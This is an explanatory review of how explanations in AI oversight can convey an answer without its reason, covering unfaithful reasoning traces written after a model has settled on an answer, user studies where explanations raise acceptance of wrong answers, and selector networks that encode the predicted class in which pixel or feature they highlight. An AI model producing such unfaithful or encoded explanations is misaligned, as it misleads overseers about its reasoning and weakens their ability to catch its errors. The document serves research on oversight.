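# Explanations that carry the answer instead of the reason in AI oversight

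## What does it mean for an explanation to carry the answer instead of the reason?

AI systems now produce more work than people can redo by hand, so the person or model checking that work often relies on an explanation. In AI oversight, the term "explanation" broadly means any text or highlighted evidence given as grounds for an output. It may be a sentence of justification, a few marked words in a document, a speech in a debate between two models, or a reasoning trace (also called chain of thought), which is the text a language model writes before its final answer.

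Explanations used in AI oversight are meant to give the checker information beyond the output itself, but some make the conclusion clear without showing what led to it. A checker who reads such an explanation may agree with the output more often without getting better at finding mistakes. Researchers have encountered this problem in several fields, under names including label leakage in work on classifiers and unfaithfulness in work on reasoning traces.

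### One question, four explanations

The situation involves an input, the system's answer, an explanation and a checker. Hase, Zhang and colleagues (2020) used almost exactly this arrangement in *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability*, where the checker was a language model that predicted the system's answer from the input and the explanation. Simulatability is how well an observer who has the explanation can predict the system's answer. In oversight, the checker usually has the harder job of deciding whether the answer is right, or whether the system deserves trust on the next question.

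Take a short multiple-choice question. Which of these objects sinks in fresh water: (A) an ice cube, (B) a cork, or (C) a solid glass marble? The system answers C. Suppose also that we happen to know why. In the system's practice questions the option with the most words was usually the right one, and the system learned to pick the wordiest option. Here are four explanations it might attach to its answer:

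- A restatement: "A solid glass marble is the object that sinks in fresh water."
- A hint: "Think of the toy that children roll along the floor."
- A density argument: "An object sinks if it is denser than water. In grams per cubic centimetre, water is 1.0, ice 0.92, cork about 0.2 and glass about 2.5."
- A word-count explanation: "In the practice questions the option with the most words was usually right, so the system picks the option with the most words."

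A reader can work out from any of the four explanations that the system answered C. Simulatability on this single question is therefore perfect for all four and can't distinguish between them, even though the checker learns quite different things from each beyond the answer.

The checker learns nothing from the restatement except the answer, so someone who did not know whether glass sinks still does not know. The hint is no better, though it looks less like repetition. Restatements are common enough that Chen, Brahman and colleagues (2022), in *REV*, named them "vacuous rationales" and built some on purpose: for a question about where to keep mushrooms fresh, with "refrigerator" as the answer, the vacuous rationale is that mushrooms can be kept fresh in the refrigerator. A milder real case comes from Hase and colleagues' data. The question was what marathon runners who push themselves too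 hard might be prone to, and the options were passing out, death and exhaustion. The model's explanation was that "if you are running too hard, you are likely to be exhausted". That sentence makes a thin causal claim, but it points to the answer mainly by naming it, and the claim gives no reason to rule out passing out.

With the density argument, the checker has a rule to apply and four numbers to look up, and could find out if one of the numbers were wrong. But the checker learns nothing true about the system, because the system never compared any densities.

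The word-count explanation gives no reason to believe that marbles sink, but it shows how the system will behave on other questions. If option A is changed to "an ice cube straight from the freezer", the system will switch to A. A checker who had read the density argument would have expected the system to stay with C.

### Leaking, faithful, plausible, correct

An explanation has answer leakage if a reader can recover the conclusion from it without following any reasons. It is plausible if readers find it convincing, and faithful if it reflects how the system reached its output. "Correct" describes only the answer.

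| Explanation | Leaks the answer | Plausible | Faithful | Helps to test the answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restatement | yes | to some readers | no | no |
| Hint | yes | hardly | no | no |
| Density argument | no | yes | no | yes |
| Word count | no | no | yes | no |

The table has no column for correctness because the answer is the same in every row, but correctness also varies independently. Given a dry pine plank from an old barn, a steel coin and a cork, the same system will pick the plank, which is wrong because the plank floats. The word-count explanation is as faithful as before, and a fluent paragraph on how heavy timber is might still convince a hurried reader. Chen and colleagues also allow for this in their measure, which can give a good score to a rationale for a wrong answer as long as the rationale supports that answer with new information.

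Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) largely shaped the current distinction between faithful and plausible explanations in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, an opinion piece about systems that process natural language. They objected that researchers kept conflating the two. In their example, a system has a separate text generator that learns to justify decisions by imitating explanations people have written. Its text will sound right because of that training, but nothing ties the text to the decision. The harm depends on who reads it. If a judge sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend and takes the attached explanation for the model's actual reasoning, a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case.

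Jacovi and Goldberg also argue that people cannot judge faithfulness by reading an explanation, since anyone who already understood the model would not need the explanation. Human ratings measure plausibility instead. Better performance by the checker does not prove faithfulness either, because an unfaithful explanation can also help a checker catch errors. They imagine a system that highlights random content words when its answer is right and random punctuation marks when its answer is wrong. Users would soon do better with these highlights than without them, even though the highlights do not show what the model relied on.

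*Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) describes "Trojan explanations", which can occur when one component of a system highlights part of a text and another makes the prediction from the highlighted part alone. The highlight is faithful by the usual standard, because the predictor saw nothing else. But the first component may have made the decision itself and signalled it by where it put the highlight, say at the start of the text for one answer and at the end for the other. In that case, a reader learns nothing from the highlighted words.

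Faithfulness is also a matter of degree. An explanation simplifies, so it will misdescribe the system on some inputs, and Jacovi and Goldberg call a strictly faithful explanation a "unicorn". They asked for graded criteria, but there is still no agreed test. Because nobody can observe the decision process directly, researchers use indirect measures, and the results vary across tasks and models. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) still describes faithfulness as an open validation problem.

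### Leakage is not itself the fault

Adding "so the glass marble sinks" to the end of the density argument makes the explanation leak the answer completely, since a reader can skip to the end and find it there. But the explanation is no worse than before, because it still contains all the densities, and most people would prefer the version with a conclusion.

Good arguments generally let the reader anticipate the conclusion, and most human explanations leak the answer. Hase and colleagues estimated how often this happens by testing whether a model could predict the answer from the explanation alone. It could do so for about 85% of human-written explanations in a set of commonsense questions, and for about 97% in a set of sentence pairs where the task is to say whether one sentence follows from the other. Hase and colleagues say they do not think leakage makes an explanation bad. Jiang, Lu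 and colleagues (2024) take the same position in *RORA*, where they test measures of explanation quality. They append the sentence "The answer is True" to a list of relevant facts (Chuck Norris is a person, people can ride horses, and so on). They argue that a good measure should give the list about the same score with or without that sentence, and should give the sentence on its own a far lower score.

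An explanation is at fault, then, when it conveys only the answer. A rough test is to remove whatever gives away the conclusion and see what is left. The density argument would still contain the densities, but nothing would remain of the restatement. The test is harder to apply to ordinary prose, because the same words often give away the answer and state the reason, as "exhausted" does in the marathon example. Hase and colleagues' leakage-adjusted score is one attempt to get around this difficulty.

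Readers do not seem to separate reasons from answers on their own. When Hase and colleagues had crowdworkers rate explanations on a five-point scale, the best predictor of a high rating was whether the explanation alone gave away the answer. The effect was small, roughly a quarter of a point, and may partly arise because good explanations tend to give away the answer. Still, it makes high ratings weak evidence that the explanations contained reasons.

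### How such explanations arise

There are three main routes, and none of them requires a system that means to deceive.

The explainer may see the answer before it writes. Hase and colleagues distinguish a reasoning mode, in which a model explains from the input alone, from a rationalising mode, in which it already has a label and writes an after-the-fact rationale to support it. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Answer-Conditioned Chains of Thought Degrade Verifiable-Reasoning Distillation in Large Language Models*, had a model solve 935 mathematics problems twice, once from the problem alone and once with the correct answer in the prompt and a request to arrive at it. They kept only solutions that ended correctly. About 47% of the solutions written with the answer in view stated it within the first fifth of the text, against 27% of those written without it. Filtering on final answers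 cannot detect this difference, because every solution passes. Lee and colleagues use "answer leakage" to mean the practice of showing the model the answer, not a property of the resulting text. An explanation written with the answer in view can still give the reason. Someone who had looked up the marble question in advance could still write the density argument, and in Hase and colleagues' comparison the rationalising models beat the reasoning ones on the leakage-adjusted score.

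Training can also reward the explainer when the checker recovers the answer, and the easiest way to earn that reward is to send the answer. *Have We Learned to Explain?* (Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues, 2021) examines a method that trains two networks together. One selects the important pixels in an image of a handwritten digit, and the other names the digit from the selected pixels. The pair reached 96% accuracy even when limited to a single pixel. Since one pixel cannot show a digit's shape, the selecting network had recognised the digit itself and used the pixel's position as a code for it. *Explanations that reveal all through the definition of encoding* (Puli, Nguyen and Ranganath, 2024) calls this encoding, which it defines, roughly, as a selection that helps predict the answer beyond what the shown values predict. The problem extends beyond this one method. *Hide&Seek* (Ellinson,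 Afshar and Cripps, 2026) shows that the usual training objective for such pairs can favour leaving out features that matter.

Written explanations are subject to the same pressure. Hase and colleagues trained models to write explanations that would help a second model predict the first model's outputs, and they added a penalty for giving the output away. It is less clear how strong the pressure is for reasoning traces. In *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory*, Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026) rewarded traces for being informative about the output and warned that, in the limit, this could make the trace a copy of the output. They did not see that happen. They suspect it helps that the model writes the trace first, when the output is not yet fully determined.

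Finally, a model may keep writing after its answer has settled. In *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later*, Datta, Zhao and colleagues (2026) interrupted reasoning traces after each sentence and made the model answer immediately. For the small model Qwen3-4B, the answer changed at some point in only 32% of queries, and after the last change the model wrote on average another 760 tokens (words or pieces of words). An unchanged answer may still involve real reasoning, though, because the model may have checked its first guess and confirmed it.

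Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Theater*, trained probes to predict a model's final answer from its internal activity. On easier questions, which mostly tested recall, the probes could do this long before a second model could predict the answer by reading the trace. On hard graduate-level science questions the gap was much smaller, and for one of the two models studied, the probes and the reader improved at almost the same pace, as expected if the model was using the written steps to reach its answer. *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* (2026) reports that, across nine models and seven benchmarks, the most common mismatch between the trace and the model's internal state was text that continued after the model had committed to an answer. These studies used open-weight models, and it is uncertain how far the pattern holds for the largest commercial systems.

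### The checker who copies

Suppose a system answers 100 questions and gets 80 right. A checker who adopts the conclusion stated in each explanation is also right 80 times. That score looks respectable, but it comes entirely from the system's accuracy, and the checker catches none of the 20 errors.

*An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2022) sets out the general relation between how often people follow a system and how accurate the two can be together. Apply it to judgements of "right" or "wrong" on the system that is right 80% of the time. A checker who accepts 80% of its answers may end up anywhere from 60% accurate, if every rejection falls on a right answer, to 100%, if every rejection falls on a wrong one. At 90% acceptance the range shrinks to between 70% and 90%. At full acceptance it closes on 80%, and the checker's own judgement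 no longer makes any difference. Over-reliance means accepting the wrong answers along with the right ones. The review *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) accordingly *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026)

 reserves the term "appropriate reliance" for people who can tell correct advice from incorrect advice and act on the difference. Following an accurate system everywhere is only compliance, however good the results look.

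In the user study *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026), participants could not verify the solutions themselves. Both reasoning traces and after-the-fact explanations made them more likely to accept an answer, whether it was right or wrong.

Average accuracy can hide the damage, or even make it look like an improvement. For example, a checker judging 100 answers without explanations might reject 10 of the 20 wrong ones and, through excess caution, 15 of the 80 right ones. That makes 75 correct judgements. If each answer then comes with an explanation that fluently restates it, and the checker accepts them all, the score rises to 80 but the number of errors caught falls from 10 to zero.

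## Do explanations help people catch wrong answers?

For years, researchers defended explanations by showing that people scored higher when an AI system explained its advice. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) pointed out in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* that in the studies they reviewed, the AI was more accurate than the people it advised, usually by a wide margin. In one study, people trying to spot fake hotel reviews were right 51% of the time on their own, the AI was right 87% of the time, and the two together were right 75% of the time. With a gap that wide, anything that makes people agree with the AI more often will raise their score, even if they get no better at noticing its mistakes.

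Bansal and colleagues ran an experiment with 1,626 participants on tasks where people and the AI were about equally good. Participants judged whether beer or book reviews were positive, or answered questions from the Law School Admission Test (LSAT), which tests verbal reasoning. The AI was right on 84% of the reviews and 65% of the LSAT questions. Everyone who worked with it saw its answer and a confidence score. Some groups also saw an explanation, either highlighted text for the reviews or a short written argument for the LSAT questions. Human experts wrote the LSAT arguments, using the same tone for wrong options as for right ones.

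Explanations made no significant difference to overall accuracy on any of the three tasks. For beer reviews, accuracy was 89% without them and 88% with them. But when the AI explained only its chosen answer, participants did better where the AI was right. Where it was wrong, they did worse on beer reviews and LSAT questions. On book reviews, explanations raised accuracy on the AI's mistakes by 5%, possibly because most of those mistakes were easy to see and taught participants to be wary.

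In *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023) found a larger effect with explanations written by ChatGPT. They asked 80 crowdworkers, 16 in each of five groups, to judge claims that other people had written to fool readers. ChatGPT's explanations gave the right verdict on 78% of the claims. People who read them were right 74% of the time, against 59% for people with no help. But on the claims ChatGPT got wrong, its readers were right only 35% of the time, against 49% for people with no help. The group with no help did not see ChatGPT's verdicts either, so the verdicts alone might have misled people just as badly.

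### Separating the explanation from the answer

Measuring what an explanation adds requires a comparison group that sees the AI's answer without it. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) included such a group in a preregistered experiment with 308 people, reported in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*. Participants answered difficult yes-or-no questions with help from a fictional assistant that was wrong half the time. Adding an explanation to the assistant's answer raised participants' accuracy from 67.2% to 78.2% when the assistant was right and lowered it from 21.8% to 17.2% when it was wrong. Overall accuracy rose from 44.5% to 47.7%, even though people caught fewer of the assistant's errors.

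Participants scored so low on the wrong answers partly because Kim and colleagues had picked questions that most people get wrong. But the explanations also made people less inclined to look further. When the assistant gave a wrong answer with no explanation, participants said 65% of the time that they would probably ask a follow-up question. With an explanation, they said so 28% of the time.

The evidence on reasoning traces is thinner. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* tested them on problems from an Indian engineering entrance exam, with 25 people in each of five groups and half the answers wrong. Its figures only partly support its conclusion that traces and after-the-fact rationales make people more likely to accept both right and wrong answers. Traces raised acceptance of right answers from 60.4% to 75.0%, but acceptance of wrong answers stayed at 54%. Rationales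 raised acceptance of wrong answers to 58.0%, but that increase is too small to mean much in a study of this size. It is safer to conclude that people accepted about half of the wrong answers whatever they saw, and that traces did not help them catch more.

Participants' ratings of the explanations were a poor guide to whether they judged the answers correctly. They rated 83% of the rationales as helpful for understanding how the AI had reached its answer, against 57% of the traces, even though a different model had written the rationales afterwards. Participants accepted 87% of answers when they found the trace helpful and 36% when they found it unhelpful, but they judged only 56% of answers correctly in the first case, against 67% in the second.

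Lim, Shin and Hong (2026), in *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, found a similar mismatch among 50 people who read GPT-5's reasoning in six formats. Some of the reasoning contained a single planted error. Participants preferred formats that set out a plan or split the problem into parts, but they were better at finding the errors in plain step-by-step reasoning. The formats they preferred also led to more false alarms on error-free reasoning.

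Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, separated the effect of an AI's answer from that of its explanation by revealing them one at a time. They gave 27 people visual puzzles in which they had to work out the missing panel of a pattern. People were right 37.0% of the time on their own, 49.8% after seeing the AI's answer and 48.8% after also seeing its explanation. Their confidence hardly changed when they saw the answer but rose when they saw the explanation, even though the explanation didn't make them more accurate.

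An answer alone can also help people mainly where the AI is right. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), people saw a model's two leading answers to 122 questions on which it had low confidence. Their accuracy rose by 17.4 percentage points where the model was right and by 5.3 points where it was wrong, and the smaller rise was not significant.

Explanations do not always make people more compliant. In *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* (2026), participants valued the explanations, and eye-tracking showed that they spent more time looking at them. But they accepted no more of the AI's advice and felt no more confident in their decisions. The paper interprets the explanation as a "reassurance cue", but since neither acceptance nor confidence changed, the explanation may have had little effect.

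The table gives the results of the experiments that scored right and wrong AI answers separately. On the LSAT questions, when the AI's answer was wrong, people had to choose the right option to be counted as correct, which is harder than just rejecting the AI's choice.

| Study and task | People | What they saw | Correct when the AI was right | Correct when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
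| Si and colleagues, true-or-false claims | 16 per group | Claim only | 61% | 49% |
| | | AI verdict and explanation | 87% | 35% |
| | | Wikipedia passages | 79% | 54% |
| Kim and colleagues, factual questions | 308 in total | AI answer only | 67.2% | 21.8% |
| | | Answer and explanation | 78.2% | 17.2% |
| | | Answer and sources | 73.4% | 31.8% |
| *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, exam problems | 25 per group | AI answer only | 60.4% | 45.8% |
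| | | Answer and reasoning trace | 75.0% | 46.0% |
| | | Answer and after-the-fact rationale | 74.0% | 42.0% |
| | | Answer and arguments for and against | 67.7% | 53.1% |
| Cohen and colleagues, LSAT questions | 20 per group | AI answer only | 62.5% | 27.5% |
| | | Answer and explanation | 89.2% | 47.5% |

Explanations helped people in every comparison when the AI was right, but when it was wrong, they clearly helped only on the LSAT questions.

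### One thousand answers

An invented example shows why an average can mislead. Suppose an AI system gives 1,000 answers, 200 of them wrong, and a checker accepts or rejects each one. The checker does this three times: with no explanations, with explanations, and with only the sentence "I am confident this is right" attached to every answer. Assume nothing carries over from one round to the next.

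| | No explanation | Explanation | "I am confident this is right" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Errors caught, out of 200 | 80 | 40 | 44 |
| Right answers rejected, out of 800 | 80 | 16 | 20 |
| Correct judgements, out of 1,000 | 800 | 824 | 824 |
| Accuracy | 80.0% | 82.4% | 82.4% |

Without explanations, the checker catches 80 errors and accepts 720 right answers, so it is correct 800 times. With explanations, it catches 40 errors, half as many, but it also wrongly rejects 64 fewer right answers, so its accuracy rises by 2.4 points.

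This happens because right answers outnumber wrong ones by four to one. If half of the 1,000 answers were wrong and the checker caught errors and rejected right answers at the same rates as before, explanations would instead lower accuracy, from 65% to 59%.

The balance also depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does. Explanations are worth having here only if missing an error does less than 1.6 times as much harm as rejecting a right answer (64 divided by 40). When the answer is a drug dose or a change to the code that protects a bank's accounts, missing an error will usually do far more harm than that.

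Right and wrong answers therefore need separate scores. A checker who catches fewer errors may have become less willing to reject answers in general, rather than worse at telling good answers from bad. In the example, the share of rejections that are justified rises from 50% to 71%. Experimenters can investigate which change has occurred by asking the checker how likely each answer is to be wrong, instead of asking only for a yes or a no.

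The third column controls for the effect of being told that the answer is right. The bare sentence contains no reasons and is the same for every answer, yet the checker is as accurate with it as with the explanations and catches slightly more errors. Without that column, a researcher might attribute the 2.4-point gain to the reasons in the explanations.

None of the experiments in the first table included such an endorsement. Bansal and colleagues' confidence scores come close, but they vary from case to case, so people can get some information from them about which answers to doubt. The nearest equivalent is the "placebic" explanation, which has the form of an explanation but no useful content. In *Beyond Satisfaction*, Shymanski, Brue and Sen (2025) gave placebic explanations, real explanations or none to three groups of 63 people who were learning when best to claim a US state pension.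 People found the placebic explanations as satisfying as the real ones. But in a later test without help, the group that had read real explanations made smaller errors than the placebic group, which did no better than the group given none.

The content of an explanation can therefore matter, and comparing it with a placebo explanation can show this. But the advice in this experiment was always correct, so the experiment could not show whether people would catch mistakes. Shymanski and colleagues cite an earlier finding by Pias and colleagues that placebic explanations made people much more likely to agree with an AI classifier than no explanation did.

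In *Quality Without Usefulness*, Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues (2026) had language models, rather than people, judge forecasts of a household's electricity use. As a stricter placebo, they gave the models explanations borrowed from other forecasts. These raised the models' confidence about as much as the real explanations did, and neither kind improved their accuracy.

A borrowed explanation also has the advantage of being about as long as a real one, unlike a single sentence of endorsement. Length can matter a good deal. *Not Too Short, Not Too Long* (2026) estimates that people had a 25% chance of correctly judging a wrong response when it was short, 54% when it was medium and 31% when it was long, although the margins of error are wide. A careful experiment would therefore use both the bare endorsement and a placebo of matching length as controls.

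### When checking is cheap

Some explanations do help people catch errors. Fok and Weld (2023), in *In Search of Verifiability*, argue that an explanation improves a decision only to the extent that it lets the person verify the answer. In their main example, an AI says there is a way through a maze and draws a path. Finding a path could take a long search, but following one that is already drawn takes seconds. If the line crosses a wall, the checker can see that this path fails, though there might still be another way through. By contrast, highlighted words in a film review may show what influenced the AI's verdict, but the checker still has to read the review to know whether that verdict is right.

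Whether an explanation lets someone check an AI's answer depends on the question. Suppose a maze has three exits and the AI has to say which is nearest. Showing the path to one exit isn't enough, because the checker would still have to find the other two paths to compare them. Fok and Weld predict that showing all three paths would help and showing only one would not.

In the marble question, the checker can test the answer using the density argument but not the word-count explanation, even though only the word-count explanation is faithful. Fok and Weld accept this consequence. They say that for a single decision, faithfulness matters less than whether the checker can verify the answer, though a faithful explanation may be more useful for debugging a system or predicting how it will behave elsewhere.

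To support the argument, Fok and Weld sorted 29 results from earlier studies by whether the explanation allowed people to verify the AI's answer. In all five cases where it did, the person and the AI together did better than either alone. Of the 24 where it did not, 21 showed no such gain. The other three did, but people did just as well with only the AI's answer and confidence score. The pattern is clear, but Fok and Weld did the sorting themselves when they already knew the results, and whether an explanation "allows verification" is partly a matter of judgement.

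One of the five was a maze experiment, *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022). Whenever the AI was wrong, its highlighted path ran through a wall. Some participants got written directions instead, which were harder to check because they had to match the words to the maze. The experiment shows that people will use an explanation to catch errors when the flaw is easy to see, but the experimenters deliberately made the flaw easy to see.

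Some of a language model's wrong explanations have visible flaws, but others may not. In Kim and colleagues' experiment, three of the twelve explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. According to one, more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, but it also listed populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent. People relied less on these answers than on wrong answers with consistent explanations. In Si and colleagues' study, self-contradiction was the most common reason people rejected wrong explanations.

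The best evidence from a current model is Cohen and colleagues' LSAT study, in which 80 people each answered ten questions with help from GPT-5. The researchers chose the questions so that the model was wrong on four of the ten. Its explanations made people more likely to follow it when it was right and more likely to find the correct answer when it was wrong. People who saw the explanations answered 72.5% of questions correctly, compared with 48.5% for people who saw only the model's answers and 60% for the model alone. One likely reason is that an LSAT question contains the whole argument, so readers can check each step of the explanation against the text.

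Fok and Weld classed Bansal and colleagues' LSAT explanations among those that do not allow verification. Cohen and colleagues tested the same expert-written explanations, and people who read them corrected 36.2% of the AI's errors, compared with 47.5% for people who read GPT-5's explanations and 27.5% for people who saw only the answer. This complicates Fok and Weld's classification, because how an explanation is written seems to matter as well as the task. But each group had only 20 people, and even those who read GPT-5's explanations left more than half of the errors uncorrected. In another study by Cohen and colleagues, which used visual puzzles, people given a language model's explanation corrected 16.2% of errors, the lowest rate of any group, though the differences between groups were not statistically significant.

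Giving people the evidence without the AI's argument has worked more consistently. Si and colleagues' participants caught more of ChatGPT's mistakes when they read Wikipedia passages instead of its explanation, and Kim and colleagues' participants caught more errors when the answer came with links to sources. In both studies, adding an explanation to the evidence reduced the benefit. However, reading the passages took about two and a half minutes per claim, compared with one minute for the explanation, and Kim and colleagues' participants opened a source for only 28% of the wrong answers that came with sources but no explanation.

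Si and colleagues also showed people arguments on both sides. This raised people's accuracy from 35% to 56% when ChatGPT was wrong, but lowered it from 87% to 73% when ChatGPT was right.

*Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind study, is the largest test of showing people evidence alone. Participants checked facts in sentences written by Gemini models. An AI fact-checker rated 1,918 sentences, and people took over the 280 on which it had low confidence. On those, the AI was right 60.5% of the time, and a majority vote of unaided people was right 71.3% of the time. The researchers also tried ten forms of assistance. When people saw the AI's verdict, explanation and confidence, they relied on the AI too much. When people saw only its search results and quoted evidence, they did better where the AI was right and no worse where it was wrong.

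With this evidence-only help, the combined system reached 91.3% accuracy on the full set of sentences, compared with 89.3% when the people had no help and 87.7% for the AI alone. But as people became more practised, the evidence stopped helping them, and the forms of assistance that pushed them towards a verdict made their judgements worse.

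## How can highlighted evidence encode a prediction?

The choice of which words or pixels to highlight can signal the system's answer, as it does in Jacovi and Goldberg's Trojan explanations. Highlights look like the safest kind of explanation because they come straight from the input, so the system cannot have invented them, while a written rationale can contain anything.

This kind of encoding can mislead a checker about which parts of the input mattered. It can also mislead developers, who often test highlights by measuring how well another model can predict the answer from them. Highlights that contain no evidence can score almost perfectly on that test.

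### How one pixel can name a digit

The two networks that identified digits from a single pixel follow a common design, in which a selector chooses which features (single pixels, words or measurements) to show and a predictor guesses the class from those alone. Developers often train the two together, rewarding correct guesses and subtracting a small penalty for each feature shown. The selector is supposed to earn the reward by finding the few features that matter most.

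Jethani and colleagues proved in 2021 that the selector and predictor networks have an easier way to score well, which is to signal the class through the position of the feature shown. Their lemma covers tasks where the input fully determines the class and there are at least as many features as classes. In these tasks, the best-scoring pair of networks never shows more than one feature. In the proof, the selector works out the class by itself and shows feature 1 for class 1, feature 2 for class 2, and so on. The predictor ignores the feature's value and uses only its position. Its guesses are as good as they would be with the whole input, and any pair that shows more features gets a higher penalty for the same guesses.

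The images of handwritten digits in this experiment have 784 pixels, so the position of a single visible pixel can encode any of 784 messages, and only ten are needed, one for each digit. Two visible pixels can encode more than 300,000 messages, enough to include a degree of confidence as well as the digit. Jethani and colleagues prove a related lemma for tasks where the input leaves some doubt about the class.

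Training does not always produce this solution, but it came close with L2X, which produced the 96% single-pixel result. A network given every pixel did only slightly better, at 97.8%. Puli and colleagues describe the chosen pixel as a black background pixel, so its value did not indicate the digit.

Jethani and colleagues exposed the code by giving the same pixels to a predictor that had never learned it. They trained this predictor, EVAL-X, on images in which each pixel had a 50% chance of being removed, regardless of what the image showed. The gaps therefore gave no information about the answer, and EVAL-X could learn only from the visible values. With the single pixels L2X selected, EVAL-X identified the digit correctly 11.4% of the time, which is about chance. For INVASE, another method that trains the two networks together, accuracy fell from 93.1% with its own predictor to 50.3% with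 EVAL-X. On chest X-rays, where the task was to spot an enlarged heart and about half the images were normal, accuracy for L2X fell from 75.0% to 54.0%.

A person shown one black pixel as the explanation for a "7" will probably notice that something is wrong. The 96% figure is harder to recognize as misleading because it looks like proof that the highlights contain the evidence.

Jethani and colleagues also developed REAL-X, which trains a new selector using a predictor trained on inputs with random gaps. Its accuracy on digits fell much less under EVAL-X, from 93.8% to 86.7%. Two radiologists ranked the highlights from four methods on 50 chest X-rays by whether they showed enough to diagnose an enlarged heart. REAL-X had an average rank of 1.08, and the next best method had 2.29.

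### Hidden switches

Highlights can also mislead when every highlighted feature is relevant. Jethani and colleagues give the example of predicting whether a patient with chest pain will die. A blood test for troponin measures heart injury. If the result is abnormal, a heart scan is the most useful next test, and if it is normal, a chest X-ray may be more useful. A selector could show the scan for some patients and the X-ray for others while always hiding the troponin result that determined the choice. The predictor can infer that result from which image it receives. Because joint training penalises each extra feature, it favours leaving troponin out.

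Ellinson and colleagues call such a feature a switch and prove a more general version of this result. In one of their examples, a café's profit depends on sales of coffee and hot chocolate when the temperature is below 20°C, and on sales of coffee, iced coffee and iced tea on warmer days. A jointly trained pair can blank out the temperature on every warm day. The predictor then treats a blank as "warm" and loses no accuracy, but the highlights wrongly suggest that temperature did not matter on those days.

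Ellinson and colleagues show that a selector-predictor pair can hide a switch at least as often as its most common setting occurs, which is half the time for a switch with two equally common settings. In their experiments with such a switch, INVASE showed it in about 51% of cases and L2X in about 58%. REAL-X showed it every time, and their own method, Hide&Seek, did the same in a typical run. Hide&Seek trains the selector and predictor together but replaces hidden features with random values drawn from the data, which makes it hard for the predictor to detect which features the selector has hidden.

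### Highlights that favour one class

The most widely used highlighting methods, including SHAP, LIME and Grad-CAM, explain one class at a time (Jethani, Saporta and Ranganath, 2023, *Don't be fooled*). They score each feature by how much it supports that class, so anyone who keeps only the top-scoring features keeps the evidence for the class and drops the evidence against it.

One example is a hospital discharge note that says the patient "denies chest pain". Based on the whole note, the patient might have a 55% chance of returning to hospital within a month. If the highlights include "chest pain" but leave out "denies", the chance may appear to be 80%.

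How much encoding matters depends on which class the method explains. Developers who test a method on past cases know the true class and may ask the method to explain it. The highlights can then predict the class better than the whole input does, which is impossible unless the choice of highlights leaks the class. Jethani, Saporta and Ranganath found this pattern with many of the seven methods they tested on heart traces, retinal images and discharge notes. Errors in the model that scored the highlights could account for some of the excess. But methods designed to avoid the leak showed a much smaller excess, so the leak is probably the main cause.

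In oversight, the method would normally explain the system's predicted class. Highlights chosen this way cannot leak the true class on average, because they depend only on the input, but they can still make the predicted class look more likely than it is. Suppose a system puts a patient's risk of death at 52%, and a doctor starting a shift has time to read only the highlighted parts of the notes. The doctor may miss findings that suggest the patient will survive. For a checker, this may be worse than the single black pixel, because the highlights look sensible but omit the evidence that would reveal a mistake.

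The paper recommends considering "distribution-aware" methods, which choose features that keep the probabilities of all the classes close to what they would be with the full input. When the other methods explained the predicted class, distribution-aware methods did better on average on the heart traces and retinal images, but slightly worse on the discharge notes. The paper leaves the effect on human decisions to future work. It also suggests using one-class methods when someone asks the same question of every case, such as which parts of a molecule help it stop bacteria from growing.

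### A definition of encoding

Puli and colleagues define encoding by comparing predictions from the shown values alone with predictions that also use the choice of features. Their definition covers both the black pixel and the hidden switch.

In symbols, let y be the label, v a set of features and x_v their values. Let E_v equal 1 if the explanation shows exactly the features in v, and 0 otherwise. The explanation encodes if, for some values a that it shows with positive probability,

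P(y | x_v = a, E_v = 1) ≠ P(y | x_v = a).

An explanation encodes a prediction only if the shown values do not already reveal that it would choose these features, and the choice gives information about the label. An explanation that always shows the same features therefore never encodes a prediction. Neither does one that picks features at random, because its choice is unrelated to the label. The label can be either the true answer or the system's own output, and a checker who wants to understand the system needs to use the system's output.

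Puli and colleagues describe three forms of encoding:

- **By position.** A system shows the patient's height when pneumonia is likely and the patient's hair colour when a cold is likely. Neither helps with the diagnosis, but which of them appears gives it away.
- **By prediction.** A review says that the writer's day was terrible but the movie was "not great". The selector sees that the verdict on the film is unfavourable and shows the word that most strongly suggests this, which is "terrible". That word describes the day. If the film had been good, the selector would have shown "good" instead, so the appearance of "terrible" reveals the verdict.
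- **By a hidden control input.** The explanation shows a heart scan or a chest X-ray depending on a troponin result that it leaves out.

All of this can happen without joint training. Puli and colleagues construct a small model that uses attention, the mechanism language models use to weigh parts of a text. The model predicts as well as possible, but highlighting the feature with the most attention leaves out the switch.

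### Three coins

In a simple example of a hidden control input, three fair coins, a, b and c, each land on 0 or 1. With probability 0.9, the label matches a if c is 1, or b if c is 0. The explanation shows whichever of a or b matters and always hides c.

Suppose the explanation shows that a is 1. Someone who knows the rules for the label, but not how the explanation's inputs are chosen, has to allow for both values of c. If c is 1, the label is 1 with probability 0.9. If c is 0, the label follows b, which is unrelated to a, so the probability is 0.5. The average is 0.7. But someone who knows that the explanation shows a only when c is 1 can put the probability at 0.9. The difference comes entirely from the selection, so the explanation encodes.

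If a stays at 0 and b stays at 1, changing c from 0 to 1 moves the highlight from b to a and changes the likely label from 1 to 0, and nobody could work out why from the highlights.

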